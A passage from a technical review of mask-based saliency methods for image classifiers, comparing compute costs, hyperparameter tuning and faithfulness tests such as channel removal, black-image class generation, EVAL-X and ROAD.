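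A separate search for each image can still be stable. Schulz and colleagues' method optimises a penalised mask for each image, and it averaged .189 on the three classifiers where Møller and colleagues tested it, almost the same as Ra-NEM's .184. Stability under noise is useful only alongside other tests, because a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score.

### Counting passes through the model

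Running times depend on hardware and code, so the next table compares the number of gradient passes each method needs, calculated from the published settings. Each pass runs the model forward on one masked image and then backward to find how the mask should change.

| Method | Settings | Gradient passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| I-GOS | 13 steps on average, about 20 points each | about 260 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's penalised mask | 300 steps | 300 |
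| EQO | 5 sizes, 100 steps each | 500 |
| Saliency as a Schedule | 200 steps, 20 insertion and 20 deletion masks | 8,000 |
| Extremal perturbations | 6 areas, 1,600 steps each | 9,600 |
| Ra-NEM, after training | one forward run | 0 |

A penalised mask takes little compute if the user already knows a good penalty weight. With Fong and Vedaldi's method, trying three weights takes 900 passes and trying ten takes 3,000, which is still less than a third of the passes needed for the full search for extremal perturbations.

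Nested methods can still take a lot of compute. Saliency as a Schedule needs 16 times as many passes as EQO, although its published tests used much smaller images. EQO takes 500 passes, but five separate searches of 100 steps would take the same number, so nesting itself doesn't explain its low count. Starting each mask from the previous one may let EQO use fewer steps, but Zhang and McMillan didn't test this.

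### Running times

The two studies that timed these methods on ImageNet images used different graphics cards. Zhang and McMillan timed explanations of VGG16 on an RTX 3090, while Møller and colleagues averaged times over their four classifiers on an RTX 4090.

| Method | RTX 3090, seconds per image | RTX 4090, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| EQO with the strict filter | 1.58 | not tested |
| Ra-NEM | not tested | .004 |
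| NEMt | not tested | .005 |
| Extremal perturbations | 33.50 | 4.672 |
| RISE | 6.34 | 12.835 |

The studies disagree about whether extremal perturbations or RISE is slower, even on VGG16 alone, where Møller and colleagues report 3.873 seconds for extremal perturbations and 16.599 for RISE. One likely reason is that Møller and colleagues searched a single area. Zhang and McMillan don't give their number of steps, but their time for extremal perturbations is 21 times that for EQO. This is close to the ratio of 19 between the pass counts above and would fit a search over all six areas.

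Zhang and McMillan also processed as many images together as each program and the card's memory allowed. Their times therefore measure throughput, and a single explanation could take longer. This matters for EQO, which must finish each mask before starting the next, whereas extremal perturbations could search all six areas of one image at once.

### The savings from training a predictor

Ra-NEM takes about a thousandth of the time that extremal perturbations takes. NEMt is almost as fast with a single mask, so the speed comes from predicting a mask instead of searching for one and has little to do with nesting.

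Ra-NEM's total computation has to include training, which takes 600,000 gradient passes for each classifier (10,000 images, 10 passes through them and six masks per image). EQO would use as many to explain 1,200 images. Ra-NEM's total running time, including training, becomes shorter than that of Møller and colleagues' version of extremal perturbations after about 140 to 250 images, depending on the classifier. A hospital or a video service that explains one model's outputs every day would soon reach that number. A researcher who wants to examine 20 images from each of several models would do better with a separate search for each image.

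The ordering lets a user change the mask's size without retraining. Finding the shortest initial part of the ordering that reaches a threshold takes at most 100 forward passes in steps of 1 per cent, with no gradients. With NEMt, changing the trade-off between size and accuracy means training the network again. Ra-NEM takes 2.1 to 2.4 times as long to train as NEMt, so training it once takes less time than training NEMt with three different weights.

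### The settings that remain

Nested methods replace lambda with other settings, some of which need little tuning. EQO's average insertion score was .509 with three mask sizes, .512 with five and .532 with nine. More sizes require more passes, and the deletion score got slightly worse, rising from .107 to .117 and .125. Five sizes are a reasonable compromise, though a user interested mainly in tiny masks would need a size below 10 per cent, the smallest of the five.

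The budget distribution is Matryoshka Attribution's closest equivalent of lambda. For attention heads and MLP blocks, changing the distribution from uniform to log-uniform lowered the method's average benchmark area by .20, about the size of the gap between the method and the sweeps.

The reference seems to matter less in training than in testing. Ra-NEM did almost as well on ConvNeXt after training with only one reference, and even blur, the worst of the three, scored .450. But when Møller and colleagues changed the test reference, the standard version scored .466 with zeros, .429 with noise and only .261 with blur. Ra-NEM still beat RISE and Integrated Gradients under all three.

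Smoothing may have no setting that suits every classifier. Møller and colleagues think it may help with ResNet-50 as well as VGG16, but hinder explanations of ConvNeXt and vision transformers, which divide images into patches. They did not test a smoothed version of Ra-NEM, so this is a guess.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each search step, also needs some tuning. Zhang and McMillan halved it for ConvNeXt. Ra-NEM avoids most of this tuning by using Prodigy, an optimiser that adapts its own step size, and Møller and colleagues used the same training procedure for all four classifiers.

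For Matryoshka Attribution, Arora and colleagues found that many learning rates work when ranking heads and blocks, but ranking individual neurons also required adjusting a constant in the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size plus this constant, which is usually $10^{-8}$. Raising the constant to $10^{-2}$ preserves more of the difference between neurons with large and tiny effects. After 50,000 training steps, this raised the benchmark area from 3.63 to 7.23 on a task about adding months, and from 1.75 to 3.98 on one about adding hours. The usual constant did slightly better on the other six tasks.

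## Whether a high insertion score shows a faithful explanation

Most evidence for nested methods consists of insertion and deletion scores. A high insertion score shows that the top-ranked regions raise the output when they appear first, but not that the network used those regions, or used them in the same way, when it processed the full image.

The usual comparison between nested methods and single masks is also unfair in both directions. Saliency as a Schedule, Ra-NEM and EQO all optimise something close to the curve used to score them. Møller and colleagues defend this objective by arguing that the best insertion curve has the best accuracy at every mask size, so optimising it generalises the usual trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. That is a good reason to choose the objective, but the score is not independent evidence for a method that optimises it.

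Single masks have the opposite problem, because the curve depends on a full ranking of the regions and a single mask doesn't give one. In the four-region example, the best mask of size two keeps B and C and hides A and D. It doesn't rank B against C, or A against D. The scores for this mask add up to 2.95 if the evaluation reveals the regions in the order B, C, A, D, but only 2.82 if it reveals D before A. Both totals are below the 3.05 for the order A, B, C, D, even though keeping B and C scores .20 higher than keeping A and B. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two kinds of explanation may introduce bias. It would be fairer to compare a single mask with other masks of the same size.

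### Optimising the insertion curve alone

Zhang and McMillan tested what happens when a method optimises insertion with no constraint on the network's internal activations. They ran EQO without its gradient filter on 3,000 ImageNet images for each of two classifiers. In the table, higher insertion and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion |
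|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO without the filter | **.729** | .185 | **.849** | .207 |
| Extremal perturbations | .473 | .130 | .516 | .149 |
| Grad-CAM | .453 | .102 | .563 | .139 |
| RISE | .431 | .103 | .480 | .125 |
| Integrated Gradients | .098 | **.039** | .154 | **.065** |

EQO had by far the highest insertion scores of the methods tested on ImageNet, but also the worst deletion scores. If the classifier had relied on EQO's top-ranked pixels, hiding them should have lowered the class probability quickly. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion scores but very low insertion scores, so neither score alone reliably shows whether an explanation is faithful.

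Both curves measure only the output. A masked image might produce the right class through internal features that contributed little to the original prediction, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. They tested for it by removing channels, the separate feature maps that make up a convolutional layer. The test has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and record the probability of its top class.
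2. In the last block of feature layers, set to zero the channel whose removal lowers this probability most. Repeat until the probability is at most half its original value.
3. Recompute the insertion curve with all the chosen channels still set to zero.
4. Divide the new area under the curve by the original area.

The result is the channel-removal ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{channels removed}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{intact}}} .$$

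Removing these channels at least halves the original image's class probability, so a ratio well above .5 suggests that the masked images depend on the channels less than the original image did. The ratio for extremal perturbations was .368 on VGG16 and .408 on ResNet-50, compared with .793 and .822 for EQO without the filter. Multiplying EQO's ratios by its insertion scores gives roughly .58 and .70, so EQO without the channels would still outscore every other method in the table with the channels intact.

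The number of channels removed doesn't explain the difference. When Zhang and McMillan removed the same number of channels from VGG16 at random, every method kept about 99 per cent or more of its score. They also repeated the main test at three layers of VGG16 with three stopping points. EQO's ratio ranged from .726 to .916, compared with .229 to .581 for extremal perturbations.

A ratio could still be high simply because the mask pushes the class probability close to 1. The probability can then stay high after some channels are removed, even if the network was using those channels to classify the masked image.

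A test from *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* doesn't have this weakness. It checks whether a search can make the network predict a chosen class from an image with no content. Zhang and McMillan ran EQO on a completely black image, once for each of the 999 ImageNet classes other than the one the network already assigned it. The reference was zero after preprocessing, roughly the average colour of the training images, so the mask could only blend black with one greyish colour.

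Without the filter, EQO made the requested class the network's top prediction in 92.8 to 100 per cent of trials across five convolutional networks. The black image contained no evidence for any of these classes, so the pattern that produced the prediction must have come from the mask itself. This shows that the search can create such patterns, but doesn't prove that it does so on a photograph.

However, the maps for photographs do look like such patterns. Zhang and McMillan measured the largest connected patch among the top 20 per cent of pixels in each of 100 maps. On average, it contained only 2.4 per cent of those pixels.

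They also compared the network's activations on masked and original images. In VGG16's last feature block, the mean squared difference was 3.62 for EQO without the filter and .67 for extremal perturbations. But cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the activations, was lower for Integrated Gradients (.260) than for EQO (.344). Dissimilar activations can therefore occur when a map fails to restore the class, not just when there is rerouting.

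### What the gradient filter restores

EQO's filter, ClipGrad, sets parts of the gradient to zero, layer by layer, as it passes back through the network. The network and the masked image stay unchanged.

Its stricter version, value matching, blocks any step that would move an activation further from its original value, whether up or down. Let $h$ be a unit's activation on the original image, $\tilde h$ its activation on the masked image, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $\tilde h$. Zhang and McMillan derive the rule by adding a penalty on the distance between the two activations, weighted by the size of the gradient. The new gradient is

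$$\tilde g = g + |g|\,\text{sign}(\tilde h - h).$$

Suppose $h$ is 2.0 and $\tilde h$ is 2.5. A gradient of −1 would raise the activation further above 2.0, and the two terms cancel to give 0. A gradient of 1 would lower it towards 2.0, and the terms add up to 2. The method leaves out this factor of 2 because it only changes the step size.

The looser version, inactivated binary matching, blocks any step that would raise a unit whose activation on the original image was zero or negative, and lets all other units change freely.

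| Measure | No filter | Looser version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, VGG16 | .729 | .566 | .512 |
| Insertion, ResNet-50 | .849 | .626 | .590 |
| Deletion, VGG16 | .185 | .081 | .117 |
| Deletion, ResNet-50 | .207 | .093 | .121 |
| Channel-removal ratio, VGG16 | .793 | .423 | .360 |
| Channel-removal ratio, ResNet-50 | .822 | .458 | .422 |
| Classes produced from black, VGG16 | 94.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
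| Classes produced from black, ResNet-50 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fragmented maps, VGG16 | 100 of 100 | 23 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

(A map counts as fragmented if its largest connected patch contains less than a quarter of its top pixels.)

Both versions bring the channel-removal ratio down to about the level of other methods, nearly eliminate the black-image patterns, and improve the deletion scores. But they also remove most of EQO's lead in insertion. Its lead over extremal perturbations falls from .256 without the filter to .039 with the stricter version on VGG16, and from .333 to .074 on ResNet-50. On ConvNeXt, the stricter version scores .513, below RISE at .541 and Grad-CAM at .588.

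A third version of the filter shows why one internal test isn't enough. It stops activations from falling below their original values but lets them rise without limit. On VGG16 its channel-removal ratio was .424, almost the same as the looser version's, yet it produced 95.2 per cent of the requested classes from a black image.

The evidence is weaker for DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. For this model, Zhang and McMillan removed the image patches that most supported the original prediction, instead of removing channels. The ratio was .453 without the filter and .397 with the stricter version. Two other attribution methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, had ratios of .467 and .462, so a ratio this high isn't unique to unfiltered EQO. EQO also didn't have the worst deletion score, with .184 against .243 for extremal perturbations. The two versions still differed clearly on the black-image test, at 99.5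 per cent without the filter and 0.1 per cent with it.

The channel-removal ratio has limits on convolutional networks too. Setting channels to zero can put a network in an unnatural state, and Zhang and McMillan found that replacing their values with averages could give ratios above one. The ratio also has no cut-off that marks an explanation as unfaithful. All masks change the activations to some extent, so the ratio is better for comparing methods than for showing that a single method is faithful.

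### The fault is not in nesting

The filtered and unfiltered versions of EQO use the same search and target areas, and both produce nested masks. Only the filter differs, so nesting doesn't by itself cause rerouting. Zhang and McMillan attribute the failure to optimising the output alone. They put extremal perturbations, without its auxiliary constraints, in the same category as unfiltered EQO. Fong and Vedaldi had already seen a single mask produce artifacts in the sky of an image when nothing kept the mask smooth.

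The extremal perturbations method builds its masks from smooth discs, which rules out fine patterns, while EQO lets every pixel vary. The low ratios for extremal perturbations therefore don't show that single masks are safer. A clearer comparison would require smooth masks in EQO or drop that requirement from extremal perturbations, but Zhang and McMillan tested neither change.

Controlling a mask's size and preventing adversarial patterns require different methods. A sparsity penalty, an area constraint or a budget distribution determines how much the mask keeps, while smoothing, noise and gradient filters restrict how it can affect the network. Unfiltered EQO kept its masks near their target areas but still rerouted the computation, so a small or well-sized mask is not necessarily faithful.

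### Small masks that people can't read

A sufficient mask can look meaningless even when no search was designed to draw a pattern. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the backward search from *What made you do this?* to image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, they kept the 5 per cent of pixels that remained longest in the search and replaced the rest with the average value. A ResNet18 classified 94.8 per cent of these fragments correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent of full images. Four people who tried to classify 100 such fragments averaged 19.2 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

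On ImageNet, a faster version of the search found that the Inception v3 classifier needed about 9 per cent of an image, on average, to reach 90 per cent confidence. These pixels were often outside the object. In a picture of a pizza, they were concentrated on the edge of the plate and the table.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation and argue that a faithful method should report such pixels if the model relies on them. A method that favours tidy, recognisable regions could hide the problem. EQO's scattered maps are therefore not enough to show that it is unfaithful, and looking better does not make a smooth map more faithful.

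But the fragments may also reflect the search more than how the network processes a full image. Another ResNet18 with the same design classified only 25.8 per cent of the first network's fragments correctly, so the search had found pixels that worked for that particular network. Carter and colleagues respond that the fragments contain real patterns in the data, because new networks trained only on fragments classified test fragments with 95.0 per cent accuracy. This argument is incomplete because a network that had seen the whole image chose which pixels to keep, so the pixels' positions could reveal the class even if their colours didn't.

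### Masks that encode the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show how much information the positions of the kept features can carry. They studied methods that jointly train a selector network, which receives the whole input and selects which features to keep, and a predictor network, which classifies the input from those features. One such method, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96.0 per cent accuracy while keeping only one pixel of each image.

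One pixel gives very little information about which digit an image shows, but its position can work as a code. The selector can recognise the digit and keep a pixel in one place for every 3 and in another for every 7. The predictor then learns which digit each position stands for. The explanation has a high score and the smallest possible area, but the pixel it marks isn't evidence for the digit.

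Jethani and colleagues detect this with a separate network, EVAL-X, trained on images in which each pixel has an even chance of being visible. The visible positions are random during training, so EVAL-X can't learn the code and has to rely on the pixel values. It classified only 11.4 per cent of the digits correctly from the single pixels L2X selected. Jethani and colleagues also developed a selection method, REAL-X, that trains its own predictor on random subsets. Its selections gave 93.8 per cent accuracy with that predictor and 86.7 per cent with EVAL-X. REAL-X still needs a penalty on the number of selected features, because training on random subsets prevents the code but doesn't keep the selection small.

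Joint training can also lead the selector to leave out a feature that matters. In three artificial tasks, one feature determined which group of other features decided the label. The selector could use that feature to choose the right group, then drop the feature itself. L2X kept the feature in 24 to 62 per cent of cases, while REAL-X always kept it.

Ra-NEM and the masking networks from Dabkowski and Gal and from Stalder and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this problem because their classifiers are frozen and can't learn a new code. But Jethani and colleagues point out that a frozen classifier has a different weakness, since simple masking gives it inputs unlike its training data. A masking network could learn to exploit the classifier's existing responses to such inputs. Formby and colleagues train their classifier and mask generator together, so EVAL-X would be a useful check on their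 masks.

### Repairing insertion and deletion tests

The shape of a mask can also distort the tests. Some researchers remove the top-ranked pixels and train a new classifier on the resulting images, so that it is tested on the kind of images it was trained on. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier on the masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85 per cent for full images. If an evaluation fills hidden pixels with one fixed colour, a retrained classifier can detect the hidden region and use its shape to predict the class.

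Their remedy, ROAD, makes the hidden pixels harder to detect by estimating each one from its eight neighbours and then adding a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. Where hidden pixels are next to each other, ROAD solves for all their values together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels and then by removing the least important. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels and the model was not retrained, the correlation between the two rankings was .01. With ROAD, the correlation rose to .58. ROAD also made retraining largely unnecessary, because the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of .84 and .94 for the two removal orders. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

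Singh and Namboodiri used this kind of fill to test Saliency as a Schedule. Zhang and McMillan suggest that realistic fills might limit rerouting, but they didn't test this.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) instead change the pixels so little that the image stays close to the original. They first check whether existing tests give bad maps low ranks. A test should rank a random map last and the output of a simple edge detector second to last. Across 15 combinations of dataset and convolutional network, deletion ranked the random map last in only 2 cases and the edge detector second to last in 3. Insertion on a blurred image ranked each correctly in 12 cases.

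Their own test passed both checks in all 15 cases. It first uses an adversarial attack to raise or lower every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, in whichever direction reduces the class probability. It then restores the original pixels in the order given by the map. If the map is good, the probability should recover quickly.

This test has its own bias, however. If each pixel changes by a small amount $\epsilon$, the total loss in class probability is approximately

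$$f(x) - f(x^*) \approx \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| ,$$

where $x^*$ is the attacked image. Restoring pixel $i$ recovers about $\epsilon\,|\partial f/\partial x_i|$, so the best order is close to a ranking by the plain gradient. The results fit this. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, came first with .562, and the plain gradient came second with .544. No other map exceeded .496. On blurred insertion, the plain gradient had the lowest score of the 14 real attribution methods. The test therefore favours gradient methods much as insertion favours nested ones, and it measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which is different from whether a region suffices alone.

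Retraining has another problem when evidence is redundant. In the sentence "The movie is great. I really liked it", a sentiment model may need only "great". A new model trained with that word hidden can use "liked" instead, which makes a correct explanation look wrong. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, recompute the importance scores after every round of removal and retraining, so that the next round can remove "liked".

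They tried this on eight text datasets with two kinds of model, and none of the four importance measures was consistently the most faithful. The procedure suits methods that can explain each new model with little computation, but it is less suitable for judging one ordering of one input, because every round replaces both the model and the ordering.

### Safeguards and missing tests

Ra-NEM has some protection against adversarial masks. It trains with three references, and its binary masks can't blend a pixel with the reference to create new shades. Its masking network also has to find patterns that work on images it hasn't seen, which is probably harder than fitting a pattern to one image.

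These measures may not be enough. Unfiltered EQO used a new random colour at every step, and its insertion scores stayed high when the test used a different reference. A binary mask can also form a fine pattern from scattered pixels.

Møller and colleagues checked whether Ra-NEM's maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They randomised the classifier's weights and compared the new maps with the originals. The average rank correlation was .051, so Ra-NEM doesn't outline the same object whatever the classifier does. Zhang and McMillan saw filtered EQO's map of a sea lion break down in a similar check. But these checks can't rule out rerouting. A pattern that exploits a network's learned weights would also change when those weights are randomised, so unfiltered EQO might well pass.

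EQO is the only nested method with results on the channel-removal and black-image tests. There are no such results for Saliency as a Schedule, Ra-NEM or the image experiment with Matryoshka Attribution. The results for single masks are also incomplete, since Zhang and McMillan applied the channel-removal test to extremal perturbations but not the black-image test.

The channel test would be easy to extend to other methods that explain convolutional networks, because it needs only a finished ordering and access to the network. The black-image test would suit Saliency as a Schedule, which can search for any chosen class. The test would need to be modified for Ra-NEM, because its masking network is trained to explain the classifier's top class and has no input for choosing another.
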